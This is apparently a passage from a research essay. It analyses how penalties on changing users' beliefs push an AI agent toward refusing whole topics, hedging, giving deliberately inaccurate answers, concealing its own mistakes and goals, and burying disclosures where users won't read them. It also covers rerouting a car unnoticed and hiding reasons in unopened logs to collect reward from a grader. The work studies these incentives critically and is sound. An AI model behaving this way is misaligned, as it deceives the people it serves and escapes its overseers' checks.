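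If the baseline is the agent's absence and users have learned the agent's habits, an agent that warns on closed nights and stays silent on open ones gets everyone across the river. Its users learn the state of the bridge every night, so its average penalty is the full 0.673λ and its average reward is 1 − 0.673λ. An agent that refuses every question incurs no penalty and earns 0.6, because its users go to the bridge every night and it is open on 60% of nights. Refusing earns more once λ exceeds about 0.59. If silence on open nights conveyed nothing, the agent would keep warning its users until λ reached 1.09. The agent may therefore stop answering at a lower penalty weight when users can interpret silence.

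The agent also has to refuse related questions. A user who gets no answer about the bridge can ask whether the detour is unusually busy tonight, or how long the drive to the hospital on the other side will take, and honest replies would often reveal the closure. How many questions the agent must refuse depends on how cleverly the user asks, so an agent that can't predict this does best to refuse anything about traffic. Language models sometimes refuse whole topics too, though usually for other reasons.

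### When withholding is justified

People also withhold information for good reasons, and one of the kitchen simulations by Klassen and colleagues includes such a case. As in the dishes simulation, the robot cooks a meal before the person comes in. Each of them loses 1 point for every action they take, and the person can't see into closed cupboards. The researchers compared three rewards for the robot. The ordinary reward counts only the robot's own points. The researchers' own reward adds, when the robot leaves, 4.01 times the total points the person can then expect to get, given what the person can observe. The third adds the same multiple but assumes the person can see everything. The researchers wrote the person's possible behaviors by hand, and the robot learned its behavior by trial and error.

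The table gives the points the person lost because of what the robot had done.

| Experiment | Ordinary reward | Person assumed to see everything | Person's limited view taken into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: needs the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B: needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: needs the dishes, checks one cupboard only | Cannot finish | 0 | 0 |
| D: wet floor with a warning sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
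| E: expired food in a cupboard | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In experiments A to C, the robot does not know whether the person will want dishes or utensils. If it assumes that the person can see everything, it puts all the dishes and utensils in the cupboard it can reach in the fewest steps, and a person looking for utensils loses a point by going to their old place first. In experiment D, a robot that takes the shortest path knocks over the sign, and the person slips. With the researchers' reward, the robot gives up 2 points to walk around the sign.

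In Experiment E, which involves withholding, the robot has opened a cupboard that contains expired food. If it leaves the door open, the person sees the food but not that it has expired, loses 3 points getting and eating it, and loses another 5 by falling sick. Only the robot with the researchers' reward takes the extra step of closing the door, which keeps the person from forming the true belief that there is food in the cupboard. The robot loses 1 point for that step but saves the person 8, which count for about 32 in the robot's total.

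A belief-change penalty with an inaction baseline would also lead the robot to close the cupboard door, because the person would not have known about the food if the robot had done nothing. If the food is fresh, the researchers' reward gives the robot no reason to close the door, and a reason to leave it open if the person could use the food. The penalty still favours closing it, which is evasion because there is no longer any harm to prevent. If the person thought there was a 10% chance of food in the cupboard, finding some has a divergence of 2.303 whether it is fresh or rotten.

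Whether closing the door is justified also depends on what else the robot could have done. The simulated robot cannot speak or write. If it could have labeled the food "expired", the person would have stayed healthy and could have thrown the food away, whereas a closed door leaves it for whoever opens the cupboard next. Under the penalty, the label would score worse than the closed door because it changes more beliefs. Similarly, when Bob's assistant told him that the mall was open, it could have also mentioned the pandemic.

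Extra information does not help when the harm comes from someone knowing at all. Klassen and colleagues mention a surprise party and cite earlier catalogues of information hazards, in which true information can do harm, such as by exposing private facts. An assistant should refuse to reveal a colleague's medical history, even if the person asking might benefit. The right policy here is to refuse all such questions, because an assistant that declines to discuss people's plans only when there is a surprise party gives the party away. So neither silence nor a blanket refusal proves evasion. Justifying either one requires identifying a harm and the person who would suffer it, and neither can be identified from the size of a belief change. The kitchen reward would not settle such cases either, since it is based on one person's points, and its designers acknowledge that real settings involve many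 people with conflicting aims.

They also describe a variant of their reward that would again let the agent stay silent without losing reward. A robot rewarded for how well the person does may rearrange the kitchen to help in ways nobody asked for. To prevent this, the designer can cap the added reward at what the person could have expected before the robot did anything. In the bridge example, a user who is about to drive to a closed bridge can expect 0. A warning raises this to 1, but the cap holds the added reward at 0. The agent then gains no added reward by speaking, even though the reward measures the user's welfare and contains no penalty for changing beliefs.

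With a poorly chosen baseline, an agent can also gain by removing information. Wang, Chitnis and colleagues (2020) considered a reward for keeping a person's belief stable. In the kitchen with the wet floor, this reward would favour knocking over the sign, because the person comes in unaware that the floor is wet and would stay unaware without the sign. An inaction baseline would discourage this, because the sign would still be standing if the robot had done nothing.

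### Objectives that leave only inaction

The penalty encourages silence because it reduces the agent's reward for influencing people. Other ways of dealing with influence can have the same effect. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for an agent that can change the person it serves. Each objective specifies which of the person's judgements should count when those before and after the change differ.

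One of their examples is a personal trainer app whose user, Diana, starts out tired. At each step, the app can either do nothing or nudge her to work out. A nudge energizes her, and without one she stays tired or becomes tired again. When tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energized, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she applies these ratings even to what the app does when she is tired.

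| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What the app does while Diana is tired |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Diana as she is at each step | Nudges her |
| Final reward | Diana as she is at the end | Nudges her |
| Initial reward | Diana as she is at the start | Nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | Diana as she would have been without the app | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Diana at each step, but the app may not alter how she develops | Nothing |
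| Myopic reward | Diana now, with no planning ahead | Nothing |
| Privileged reward | Whichever Diana the designer picks | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every Diana the app could bring about | Nothing |

Over three steps, constant nudging earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 under the real-time objective, and leaving Diana alone earns 30, so the app nudges. ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction. From the allowed options, it picks one that can't be improved on for one version without making things worse for another. The tired Diana rates three steps of inaction at 30 in total, and a single nudge lowers her total to −80, so only inaction is allowed. ParetoUD leads to inaction in four of the five examples for which the paper lists optimal behaviour.

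Doing nothing may be right for Diana, who might have good reasons to rest. But her example has the same mathematical structure and numbers as the one in which an app turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so any objective that uses only those numbers has to treat the two alike. An objective that stops the app from converting Bob also leaves Diana on the couch. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to choose between cautious objectives that risk favouring inaction and explicit judgements about which influence is acceptable.

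Factual information may be an easier case than motivation. A user who hears that a bridge is closed no longer wants directions to it, but still wants the same thing from the drive. Carroll and colleagues accept that it would be strange to treat this as a change in the user's values, and suggest that a designer could model beliefs separately. They doubt that this can be done cleanly, because the usual methods for learning what people want mix their beliefs, moods and preferences. An agent trained with such a method may therefore treat a correction about the bridge as an attempt to change the user.

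Lindner and colleagues describe another way a penalty can lead to inaction. When small actions have many consequences, everything the agent does leads far from the baseline, so even ordinary, useful actions incur a high penalty. The agent then does nothing unless the penalty is weighted so lightly that it no longer prevents harm. They consider this a serious problem for actions the agent needs in most tasks, such as moving around, but less of one for rare actions, such as firing a weapon.

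An assistant's ordinary action is to answer questions, and a single answer can shift many beliefs. A user who hears about the closure may also revise their beliefs about the council, the weather, tomorrow's commute and the agent's reliability. Suppose the answer shifts 25 of these beliefs, all independent, by 0.05 nats each, which is about the shift when a probability moves from 0.5 to 0.66. Together they add 1.25 nats to the 0.916 for the belief about the bridge. At λ = 0.5 the penalty is then 1.08, which exceeds the value of the answer, so the agent says nothing.

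An agent whose predictor covered only the bridge would have answered. Lindner and colleagues make the same point about physical effects, arguing that agents that predict consequences in more detail have a stronger incentive not to act. Weakening the predictor is a poor remedy, because the agent needs good predictions to avoid real harm. Describing the world more coarsely can help, for example by counting only beliefs about roads, but a capable agent may develop its own, finer description. Armstrong and Levinstein would ignore effects that nobody could have foreseen. In their example, an AI gives an unpredictable voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and this decides a very close election. They don't count this as high impact, because many other small events could also have swung the result. This exemption would not cover the 25 shifts in belief if the agent can predict them.

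### Beliefs about the agent itself

Users also have beliefs about the agent, such as whether it did anything and whether it made a mistake. One measure of impact that Armstrong and Levinstein propose is how easily someone could later detect that the AI had ever been active. In their analogy, if nobody today can tell from the evidence whether a particular inhabitant of nineteenth-century London existed, that person probably had very little impact.

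The formal version works as follows:

- Take the state of the world at some later time, perhaps 50 years on.
- Give an ideal reasoner a random sample of the facts about it, starting small and adding more.
- Stop when the sample is expected to be more than ten times as likely on one hypothesis as on the other, where the hypotheses are that the AI was switched on and that it was not.
- Record the proportion of all the facts that the reasoner needed.

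A reasoner who starts at even odds that the AI was active, then sees evidence favoring that claim by ten to one, ends up 91% sure of it. The measure therefore concerns a change in belief about this single claim. The less evidence the reasoner needs, the greater the AI's impact. The printed formula sets the penalty equal to the proportion of evidence needed, which would penalize an AI more for being harder to detect. A designer would have to reverse the formula to get the intended effect.

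Armstrong and Levinstein had very powerful systems in mind, which would leave traces everywhere if they started to take over the world's resources. A penalty on traces makes sense for such systems, but it discourages an assistant from doing almost any visible work. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that people may report and discuss the mere fact that an AI did something, and that this could influence economic policy or the development of AI. In that case no penalty weight is safe, because the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact. They also consider placing something else, such as a person or a chatbot, in the AI's sealed environment to send a message if the AI stayed off. The AI could then send messages without revealing that it was on, but its best strategy would be to imitate the person or chatbot perfectly. They avoid this by exempting the message, or its announced success,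 from the penalty.

A penalty on changing the user's beliefs also discourages an agent from reporting its own errors. Suppose the agent told the user this morning that the bridge was open, and has since found out that it misread the notice. The user trusts the agent and puts the probability of such a mistake at only 0.05. Admitting the mistake produces a divergence of −ln 0.05, or 3.00, before counting any change in the user's beliefs about the bridge. At λ = 0.5, the penalty for this divergence alone is 1.5, while getting the user across the river is worth only 1. If the user had put the probability of a mistake at 0.3, the penalty would be 0.6. The penalty for admitting a mistake is therefore largest for the agents that people trust most, which they are also least likely to check for mistakes.

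Agents can also hide things about themselves through their actions. In *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) trained an agent whose goal a second agent did not know. They added a term to its reward for the mutual information between its goal and either its actions or the states it passed through. The agent learned to make its goal easy to recognize when the term had a positive weight, and to hide it when the weight was negative. In two simple games, the second agent earned more when the first revealed its goal and less when the first hid it. The negative weight amounts to a penalty on changing the observer's belief about the agent's goal, because the mutual information equals the average divergence of that belief from the observer's prior belief. The first agent learned to hide its goal without a model of the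 second or any contact with it. The games are small and involve no language, but the results are direct evidence that training with such a penalty can produce concealment.

People also hide facts because of what sharing them would suggest about the speaker. *Self-Censorship of Hard Information* (Orzach, 2025) models an adviser who may know a fact he can prove and who cares whether the decision-maker thinks he is unbiased. In one example, the decision-maker must choose between two policies and picks the first unless she learns something new. Biased advisers always want the second. Suppose the fact supports the second policy, so that she and the unbiased advisers would want it too. If biased advisers are more likely to find such facts, an adviser who presents one seems more likely to be biased. For instance, if half of all advisers are unbiased, and they find the fact 20% of the time while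 biased advisers find it 40% of the time, presenting it lowers the chance that the adviser is unbiased from 50% to 33%. When advisers care enough about their reputation, none of them presents the fact, and the decision-maker chooses the wrong policy.

An AI agent could face a similar incentive if training penalizes it whenever users come to suspect it of pushing an agenda. The match is imperfect because Orzach's adviser wants to look unbiased, whereas a belief-change penalty applies even when users come to think better of the agent. The model fits best when users already trust the agent and an unexpected fact can only make them more suspicious.

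In Orzach's model, the problem goes away if advisers commit in advance to what they will disclose, the person they advise can see that commitment, and they care enough about their reputation. Committing to selective disclosure would then make an adviser look biased, so they all commit to disclosing everything. An assistant's operator could similarly publish a rule that the assistant reports every closure it knows of, and users would then learn little about its motives from any particular report. A rule that the assistant reports every mistake it finds in its earlier answers would help less, because users would still learn from each report that it was wrong.

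## Hedging and vague answers

An agent that chooses its own words can do more than tell the full truth or stay silent. When the bridge is closed, it can say so, or it can say that the bridge is probably closed, that it may be closed, or that crossings sometimes shut at this time of year. The weaker the statement, the less it changes a trusting user's belief, and the lower the penalty.

Hedging means saying something weaker or vaguer than the agent's own evidence supports. "The bridge may be closed" is a hedge if the agent has read the closure notice, but a fair report if it has only seen a storm warning. To tell whether an answer is a hedge, we therefore need to know what evidence the agent had, which is easiest in experiments where the researcher gives a language model that evidence.

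### Caution, brevity and tact

An agent that reports its uncertainty honestly leaves no gap between what it believes and what it says. If all its evidence makes a road closure 70% likely, "probably closed" is the right answer. Hedging is harder to identify when the agent can defend its estimate using only part of its evidence. Suppose it has read a closure notice of a kind that is wrong one time in five, and can also see on a traffic camera that the barrier is down. A probability of 0.8 matches the record of such notices, but it is a hedge because it ignores the camera, which is better evidence. Under a belief-change penalty, the agent gains by using whichever defensible estimate is closest to what the user already thinks.

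A brief answer can leave a lot out without hedging. If a user asks whether a bridge is open, "closed" tells them everything they asked. "Take the detour" is harder to classify. It fully answers a user who asked which way to go, but a user who asked about the bridge learns which road to take without being told whether the bridge is open. That user may have asked only to choose a road.

Polite wording still conveys the message if the listener knows the convention. Between colleagues, "you might want to think about the detour" can mean that the bridge is not an option, but someone who learned English recently may hear an optional suggestion. For that listener, the tactful sentence works as a hedge, and an agent with a good model of its listeners can predict which of them will miss the message.

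### The smallest push that changes the choice

Suppose the user adopts whatever belief the agent's words convey. The bridge is closed, but the user initially gives this a probability of only 0.2. With payoffs of 1 and 0, they prefer the detour when that probability is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 they are indifferent, and we assume they take the detour.

The task reward depends only on the road, so the agent gains nothing by moving the user past 0.5. If p is the user's starting probability for the truth, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a belief of 0.5 from that prior is

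½ ln(0.5/p) + ½ ln(0.5/(1 − p))

For p = 0.2, this divergence is 0.458 − 0.235 = 0.223. Making the same user certain gives a divergence of 1.609, about seven times as large. At λ = 0.5, the agent's total reward is 0.89 if it stops when the user's belief reaches 0.5 and 0.20 if it tells the full truth.

| Probability the user gives the truth | Divergence to reach 0.5 | Divergence to reach certainty |
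|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.916 |
| 0.2 | 0.223 | 1.609 |
| 0.1 | 0.511 | 2.303 |
| 0.01 | 1.614 | 4.605 |

The agent can leave the user undecided without saying anything false. It can mention that the bridge closed twice last month, or that a friend of the user took the detour today, and stop when it predicts that the user is undecided.

Hedging also gets more people across the river. At λ = 0.5, an agent that can only tell the full truth or stay silent gives up on anyone who gives the truth a probability below 0.135. If the agent can also hedge, that threshold falls to about 0.005. The option to hedge therefore makes the penalty less harmful, if harm is judged by the road people take.

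But these users take the detour while thinking the bridge is as likely to be open as closed. A passer-by who says "I think it's open" can send them back, and they have no reason to warn anyone else. The agent also has to know how sure each user must be before taking the detour. Suppose half of all users dislike the detour and take it only if they are at least 70% sure the bridge is closed, and the agent can't tell which users these are. Moving a user from 0.2 to 0.7 produces a divergence of 0.583. Once λ exceeds about 1.39, the agent scores higher by moving everyone only to 0.5, and half of them drive to the closed bridge.

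### When the user knows how the agent answers

Softer wording limits the change in belief only for people who take it literally. If the agent says "the bridge may be closed" on closed nights and never on open ones, a regular user learns that the phrase means "closed" and becomes certain when they hear it. To keep the change small, the agent has to use the phrase on some open nights too, and so mislead the user some of the time.

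To find out how often, suppose the bridge is open on half of all nights and the user knows this, so their prior is 1/2. The agent always knows whether the bridge is open and gives one of two answers, which is correct with probability q. The user knows q, so they assign the answer a probability of q and follow it, and they take the right road on a share q of nights. At q = 1 the agent tells the full truth. At q = 1/2 its answers carry no information, so they are equivalent to silence. The agent picks the q with the highest average reward after the penalty.

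**Kullback–Leibler penalty.** The average divergence is the mutual information between the answer and the fact, which here equals ln 2 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q). The agent maximizes

q − λ[ln 2 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)]

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

1 − λ ln[q/(1 − q)] = 0

so q/(1 − q) = e^(1/λ), and therefore

q = 1/(1 + e^(−1/λ))

At λ = 1 this is 0.731. The agent has the right answer every night but gives the wrong one on 27% of nights. Its average reward is 0.620, compared with 0.5 for silence and 0.307 for the full truth.

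**Linear penalty.** If the deviation measure is the absolute difference in probability, the penalty is λ(q − 1/2). The agent maximizes q − λ(q − 1/2), which is linear in q with slope 1 − λ, so it gains nothing by hedging. It tells the full truth (q = 1) if λ is below 1 and nothing (q = 1/2) if λ is above 1.

**Quadratic penalty.** If the measure squares the difference, the penalty is λ(q − 1/2)². The derivative of the reward is 1 − 2λ(q − 1/2), which is zero at q = 1/2 + 1/(2λ). Since q can't exceed 1,

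q = min(1, 1/2 + 1/(2λ))

| Penalty weight λ | Kullback–Leibler | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.731 | Any q is equally good | 1 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The shape of the penalty therefore decides whether the agent hedges or refuses. Each extra point of accuracy brings the same task reward, so the agent's choice depends on how the added penalty for that point changes as q rises. Under the divergence, the added penalty starts at zero when q is 1/2 and grows without limit as q approaches 1, so at any positive weight the agent chooses a q between the two. Under the linear penalty, it is constant, so the agent chooses either 1/2 or 1. Under the quadratic penalty, it starts at zero and reaches only λ at full accuracy, so the agent stays fully truthful until λ passes 1.

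Refusal is easier for a designer to notice than a drop in accuracy. When the weight of a linear penalty passes 1, the agent stops informing anyone, which the designer can immediately see is wrong. An agent whose accuracy has fallen to 73% still answers every question, and no single answer looks unusual.

### Rational inattention

Economists already know the formula for q under the Kullback–Leibler penalty. In the theory of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced, a person can learn anything before choosing, but learning takes effort. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) accounts for this effort by subtracting λ times the mutual information between the facts and what the person learns from the person's payoff. The amount subtracted is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions the person would have to ask. If the options look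 equally good beforehand, the person picks option i with probability proportional to e^(vᵢ/λ), where vᵢ is the option's true value. With payoffs of 1 and 0, they choose correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/λ)), which is also the hedging agent's accuracy.

Several other results also apply here because the mathematics is the same. Matějka and McKay prove that receiving two different signals that lead to the same choice is wasteful. A penalized agent therefore needs only one message per option. If the user has two roads to choose from, the agent has no reason to send a third message about how long the bridge will stay closed, unless that would change which road the user takes.

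Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) point out in *Rational Inattention* that the beliefs people end up with also tend not to depend on where they started. At λ = 1, the agent's answers leave the user giving the bridge a probability of either 0.731 or 0.269 of being open, and a small change in the prior only changes how often the agent gives each answer. Suppose the user has a prior of 0.6 and the bridge really is open on 60% of nights. For the two beliefs to average 0.6, the agent has to say "open" on about 72% of nights. It says "open" on 87% of open nights, but it says "closed" on only 52% of closed nights. The user still takes the right road 73% of the time, compared with 60% without the agent.

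If the user's prior is 0.8 and the bridge is open on 80% of nights, the agent tells them nothing. No mixture of 0.731 and 0.269 averages 0.8. To give useful warnings on some nights, the agent would have to raise the user's belief above 0.8 on the others, and at λ = 1 the penalty for this exceeds the gain from the warnings. Silence scores 0.8, because the user always takes the bridge and is right on 80% of nights. On the other 20%, they drive to a closed bridge without warning. Answers that are correct 90% of the time score 0.9 − 0.248 = 0.652, and the full truth scores 1 − 0.500 = 0.500.

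Higher stakes can lead the agent to give information it would otherwise withhold. Matějka and McKay show that multiplying all payoffs by a number has the same effect on choices as dividing λ by that number. At λ = 1, the user with a prior of 0.8 starts to get warnings once the right road is worth more than about 1.39.

Maćkowiak and colleagues apply the model to an employer who decides whether to hire an applicant. If the employer starts with a strong enough belief based on the applicant's gender or race, the employer accepts or rejects the applicant without looking at the individual at all. An assistant that summarizes applications under a penalty for changing the employer's beliefs would have a similar reason to say nothing about the applicants the employer has prejudged, even if it had read every application in full.

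Rational inattention doesn't justify an agent leaving people uninformed. In *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026), an individual may leave some uncertainty unresolved because learning more isn't worth the effort. That person makes the mistakes but also saves the effort. The user at the river saves no effort, since "the bridge is closed" is as easy to read as "the bridge may be closed". The agent already has the information, and the penalty exists only because a designer put it in the reward.

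The exact numbers also depend on measuring information by entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty used to define mutual information. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) show in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that other information costs can produce many other patterns of choice, as the linear and quadratic penalties do here.

### Costly persuasion

In rational inattention, the same person gathers and uses the information. *Costly Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2013) separates the two roles. A sender chooses what evidence a receiver will see, and incurs a penalty proportional to how much that evidence reduces uncertainty on average. The paper's measures of uncertainty include entropy and residual variance. For a yes-or-no question with a prior of 1/2, residual variance gives the quadratic penalty, up to a constant factor.

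In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and convicts if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor designs the investigation and is legally required to report its full outcome.

| Cost parameter | What the investigation does | Convictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leaves the judge at 0 or 0.5 | 60% |
| 2 | Leaves the judge at 0.15 or 0.5 | 43% |
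| 10 | Nothing, since the prosecutor does not investigate | 0% |

The prosecutor moves the judge's belief to exactly 0.5, as the hedging agent does with the user who takes its words at face value. Unlike the agent, the prosecutor isn't trying to help. Belief-change penalties target this kind of influence, and a higher penalty does reduce it. But the judge decides correctly in 70% of cases at all three penalty levels, so she is no better off when the prosecutor persuades her less often.

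The user in the bridge example does worse because the agent's task reward is the user's gain. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that when sender and receiver want the same thing, a larger penalty must reduce the receiver's payoff. They also construct a case in which a small penalty helps the receiver. Without a penalty, the sender reveals everything about a question of little importance to the receiver and nothing about a more important one. The small penalty leads the sender to reveal something about the important question. A penalty can therefore help users if the agent's aims differ from theirs in certain ways, but the example depends on carefully chosen preferences.

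The comparison is limited because Gentzkow and Kamenica measure the cost from a fixed reference belief, while a belief-change penalty depends on the user's own starting belief. They use a fixed reference because a drug trial costs the same whatever the regulator already thinks.

The other assumption is that the sender commits to a way of producing evidence and can't change the result. *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (2024) studies senders who already know something when they design their experiment. The agent at the river knows the whole answer before it speaks, and this can stop it from hedging. Suppose users expect answers that are right 73.1% of the time. At λ = 1, either answer then incurs a penalty of 0.111, so on any given night the agent does better to give the correct one. If it always does, users eventually trust it completely and the penalty rises to 0.693. Telling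 the full truth then scores 0.307, less than the 0.5 for silence. An agent that decides afresh every night therefore ends up silent at this weight, and it keeps hedging only if something holds it to its answering rule.

Training can have this effect if it scores each version of the agent against users who have had time to learn its habits. If the model of users' beliefs stays fixed while the agent learns, training gives the agent no incentive to follow the rule.

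### Randomized response

Survey researchers use deliberately unreliable answers to study topics such as drug use and insider trading, about which people often lie or refuse to reply. In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed randomized response, in which chance decides whether a person answers truthfully. In a common version, the respondent flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, they tell the truth, and if it lands heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. They give the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and anyone who says "yes" can attribute it to the coin.

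The rule limits how much a single answer can change anyone's belief. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone for whom it is true (3/4) as from someone for whom it is false (1/4). By Bayes' rule, a "yes" can multiply a listener's odds that it is true by at most 3. That raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.75, or one of 0.1 to 0.25.

*Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2014) studies this kind of limit in general. A method of answering satisfies local differential privacy if no reply is more than e^ε times as likely under one truth as under another. For a two-valued question, randomized response reaches this limit by telling the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), so the 3/4 rule corresponds to ε = ln 3, about 1.10. This is also the formula for the hedging agent's q, with ε = 1/λ. At λ = 0.91, an agent under the Kullback–Leibler penalty therefore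 answers truthfully about 3/4 of the time, like a survey respondent with two coins. A quadratic penalty gives the same accuracy at λ = 2.

A limit on the odds is stricter than a penalty on average change, because it applies to every answer and every prior. It can also make an answer too weak to change the user's decision. If the user thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the bridge is open, the odds are 4 to 1, and the answer "closed" lowers them only to 4 to 3. The user still thinks the bridge is more likely open than closed, and drives to it.

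Researchers who want a total can correct for the noise. If a share r of respondents says "yes" under the 3/4 rule, the true share is about 2r − 1/2, so 35% saying "yes" implies a true rate of 20%. But the noise makes a survey less precise. Kairouz and colleagues find that, for hypothesis testing, n noisy answers give about as much information as ε²n plain ones when ε is small. At ε = 0.1, 10,000 noisy answers are about as informative as 100 plain ones. Correcting a total doesn't help the user at the river, who wants a single fact.

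But they could ask again. If the agent drew new random noise for each answer, three replies of "closed" would multiply the odds they give to a closure by 27. To limit the total change in their beliefs, the agent has to choose one answer and repeat it all evening, even if it is wrong. Hearing the same answer three times is therefore not evidence that it is honest.

The agent also doesn't have to add equal noise to both answers. *Context-Aware Local Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that randomized response is the best rule for a two-valued question when both answers need the same protection, under any measure of usefulness that can't increase when the answer is scrambled further. If only one answer is sensitive, Mangat's variant of randomized response does better. In the bridge example, this variant would limit only how far the agent can raise the user's belief that the bridge is closed.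 With the same factor of 3, the agent always says "closed" when the bridge is closed, and also says it on a third of open nights. A user with a prior of 0.6 that the bridge is open then never drives to a closed bridge, takes an unnecessary detour on 20% of nights, and is right 80% of the time. Under the symmetric 3/4 rule, the user is right 75% of the time, and some of their mistakes are trips to a closed bridge.

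A survey respondent adds noise to protect themselves, and the researchers know how likely the noise is because they designed the procedure. When a penalized agent hedges, the noise protects no secret, and the user may not know it is there.

### Why people equivocate

People also become vague when every plain answer would have a bad result. The psychologist Janet Bavelas and her colleagues tested this in a series of experiments. In *A Situational Explanation of Discourse* (Bavelas, Black and colleagues, 1986), they argue that people equivocate when they face an avoidance–avoidance conflict, a choice between two unattractive replies. For example, someone whose friend asks about an awful haircut can only answer plainly by lying or hurting the friend's feelings.

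To measure vagueness, they had judges rate each message on four questions: whether it is the speaker's own opinion, how clear it is, whether it addresses the person who asked, and whether it answers the question directly. Ratings of directness differed between conflict and no-conflict conditions in all 19 of their earlier experiments.

In one experiment, students imagined being a Member of Parliament whose district was getting a new highway, and wrote a telegram answering a reporter who asked, "Which route do you prefer, Route A or Route B?" When one route was clearly better and voters favoured it, the students named it. When both routes had advantages and drawbacks and voters were evenly split, the students gave vague replies that didn't answer the question. They had time to choose their words, so haste doesn't explain the vagueness. Honest uncertainty might, since neither route was clearly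 better in that case.

A field study at the Canadian Liberal Party's 1984 leadership convention partly avoids this problem. The day before the vote, an interviewer asked delegates whether the party could win the next election under John Turner, the leading candidate. Turner's supporters could say yes. Supporters of his rival Jean Chrétien had to either concede a point to Turner or predict that their own party would lose. Chrétien supporters' replies scored 0.98 on the combined scale, where higher means vaguer, compared with −0.98 for Turner supporters' replies. Chrétien's supporters also took longer to start speaking, 1.80 seconds compared with 0.75.

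The study is weak evidence on its own. The researchers analyzed only 12 of the 38 interviews, six from each side, and the delegates had picked their own candidates, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The reply with the highest vagueness score opened with a flat no ("Ah no. I really don't.") and then rambled about the party's prospects in different regions. Without that reply, the average for Chrétien's supporters drops to 0.46, still well above the other group's.

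A penalized agent that knows the bridge is closed faces a similar choice. Saying "closed" incurs the penalty, and saying "open" sends the user the wrong way and loses the task reward. The human studies suggest that such a choice is enough to make otherwise direct people answer vaguely. They can't show that an agent will do the same, because people are avoiding embarrassment and conflict, whereas the agent is responding to a numerical reward. But a language model wouldn't have to invent equivocation, because it has learned from human text that is full of it.

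Researchers disagree about whether equivocation is dishonest. In *Interpersonal Deception VIII*, Buslig and Roiger reanalyzed five of the Bavelas studies. They found equivocal statements less clear and less complete than truthful ones, and classed equivocation as a common type of deception. Two experiments by Susan Kline's group, described in Improbable Research's *Nonstraightforwardness* (2012), found that people consider equivocal messages appropriate when the speaker is in an avoidance–avoidance conflict, and prefer direct ones otherwise. A user who asks about a bridge has no reason to think the agent faces such a conflict, so they are likely to take a vague reply for honest uncertainty.

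## Giving information that will be ignored

A hedging agent says less than it knows, but an agent can also state everything it knows and leave the user's belief unchanged, if it predicts that the user won't take the statement in. This ineffective disclosure benefits the agent only when the task reward depends on what the agent says and the penalty depends on what people believe afterwards.

Let r be the probability that the user reads and believes a message, and assume that a message they miss leaves their belief unchanged. If the agent earns 1 for stating the closure, whether or not anyone takes it in, its expected total is

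1 − λrD

where D is the divergence that the plain truth produces. The user at the river gives the closure a probability of 0.4, so D is 0.916. At λ = 0.5 the agent earns 0.54 for an answer the user is certain to take in, 0 for silence, and 1 for a statement nobody reads. A smaller weight makes the plain answer more attractive than silence, but the buried answer earns the same task reward as the plain one, so even a tiny saving in penalty favours burying it.

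### Where the task reward attaches

A designer can reward the text of the answer, the result of the user's action, or the user's resulting beliefs.

In chatbot training, a person or another model often reads the answer and scores it. The grader's job is to read the whole list of travel notices, whereas the user stops after the third item. The grader could therefore deduct points for burying the closure, if the deduction is large enough. Suppose the user takes in a plain answer 95% of the time and a buried one 5% of the time. Burying the closure then reduces the agent's penalty by 0.9λD, or 0.41 at λ = 0.5, and a deduction larger than that stops the agent from doing it. For a user who gave the closure a probability of only 0.01, the reduction is 2.07, which is more than the whole task reward. No deduction gets that user a plain answer, because once the deduction passes about 0.88, the agent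 does better by saying nothing.

If the reward depends on which road the user takes, the expected total for a message is r(1 − λD). An unread message earns 0, the same as silence, so the agent gains nothing by writing one. The agent earns 0.54 by telling the user plainly, but if it controls the navigation and the user doesn't notice the detour, it earns 1 by changing the route without explaining. A designer might then require a written reason for every action. But if a grader scores the reason as text, the agent can change the route, put the reason in a log the user never opens, and collect both rewards.

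**The beliefs.** Suppose the agent earns the user's gain in accuracy, ln(q/p), where p and q are the probabilities the user gives the truth before and after. An unread message leaves q equal to p and earns nothing. Burying is useless here, but hedging isn't. The agent's total, ln(q/p) minus λ times the divergence, peaks where

1/q = λ ln [q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))]

The right-hand side grows without limit as q approaches 1, so at any positive weight the agent stops before reaching certainty. For the user at 0.4 and λ = 0.5, it stops at about 0.87.

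The table compares the totals for this user at λ = 0.5. Hedging moves the user to 0.5 when the reward depends on the outcome and to 0.87 when it depends on beliefs. The text grader is assumed to give no credit for a hedge.

| What the agent does | Text pays | Outcome pays | Beliefs pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Says it plainly | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Says it where nobody reads it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
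| Hedges | 0 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Reroutes the car unnoticed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

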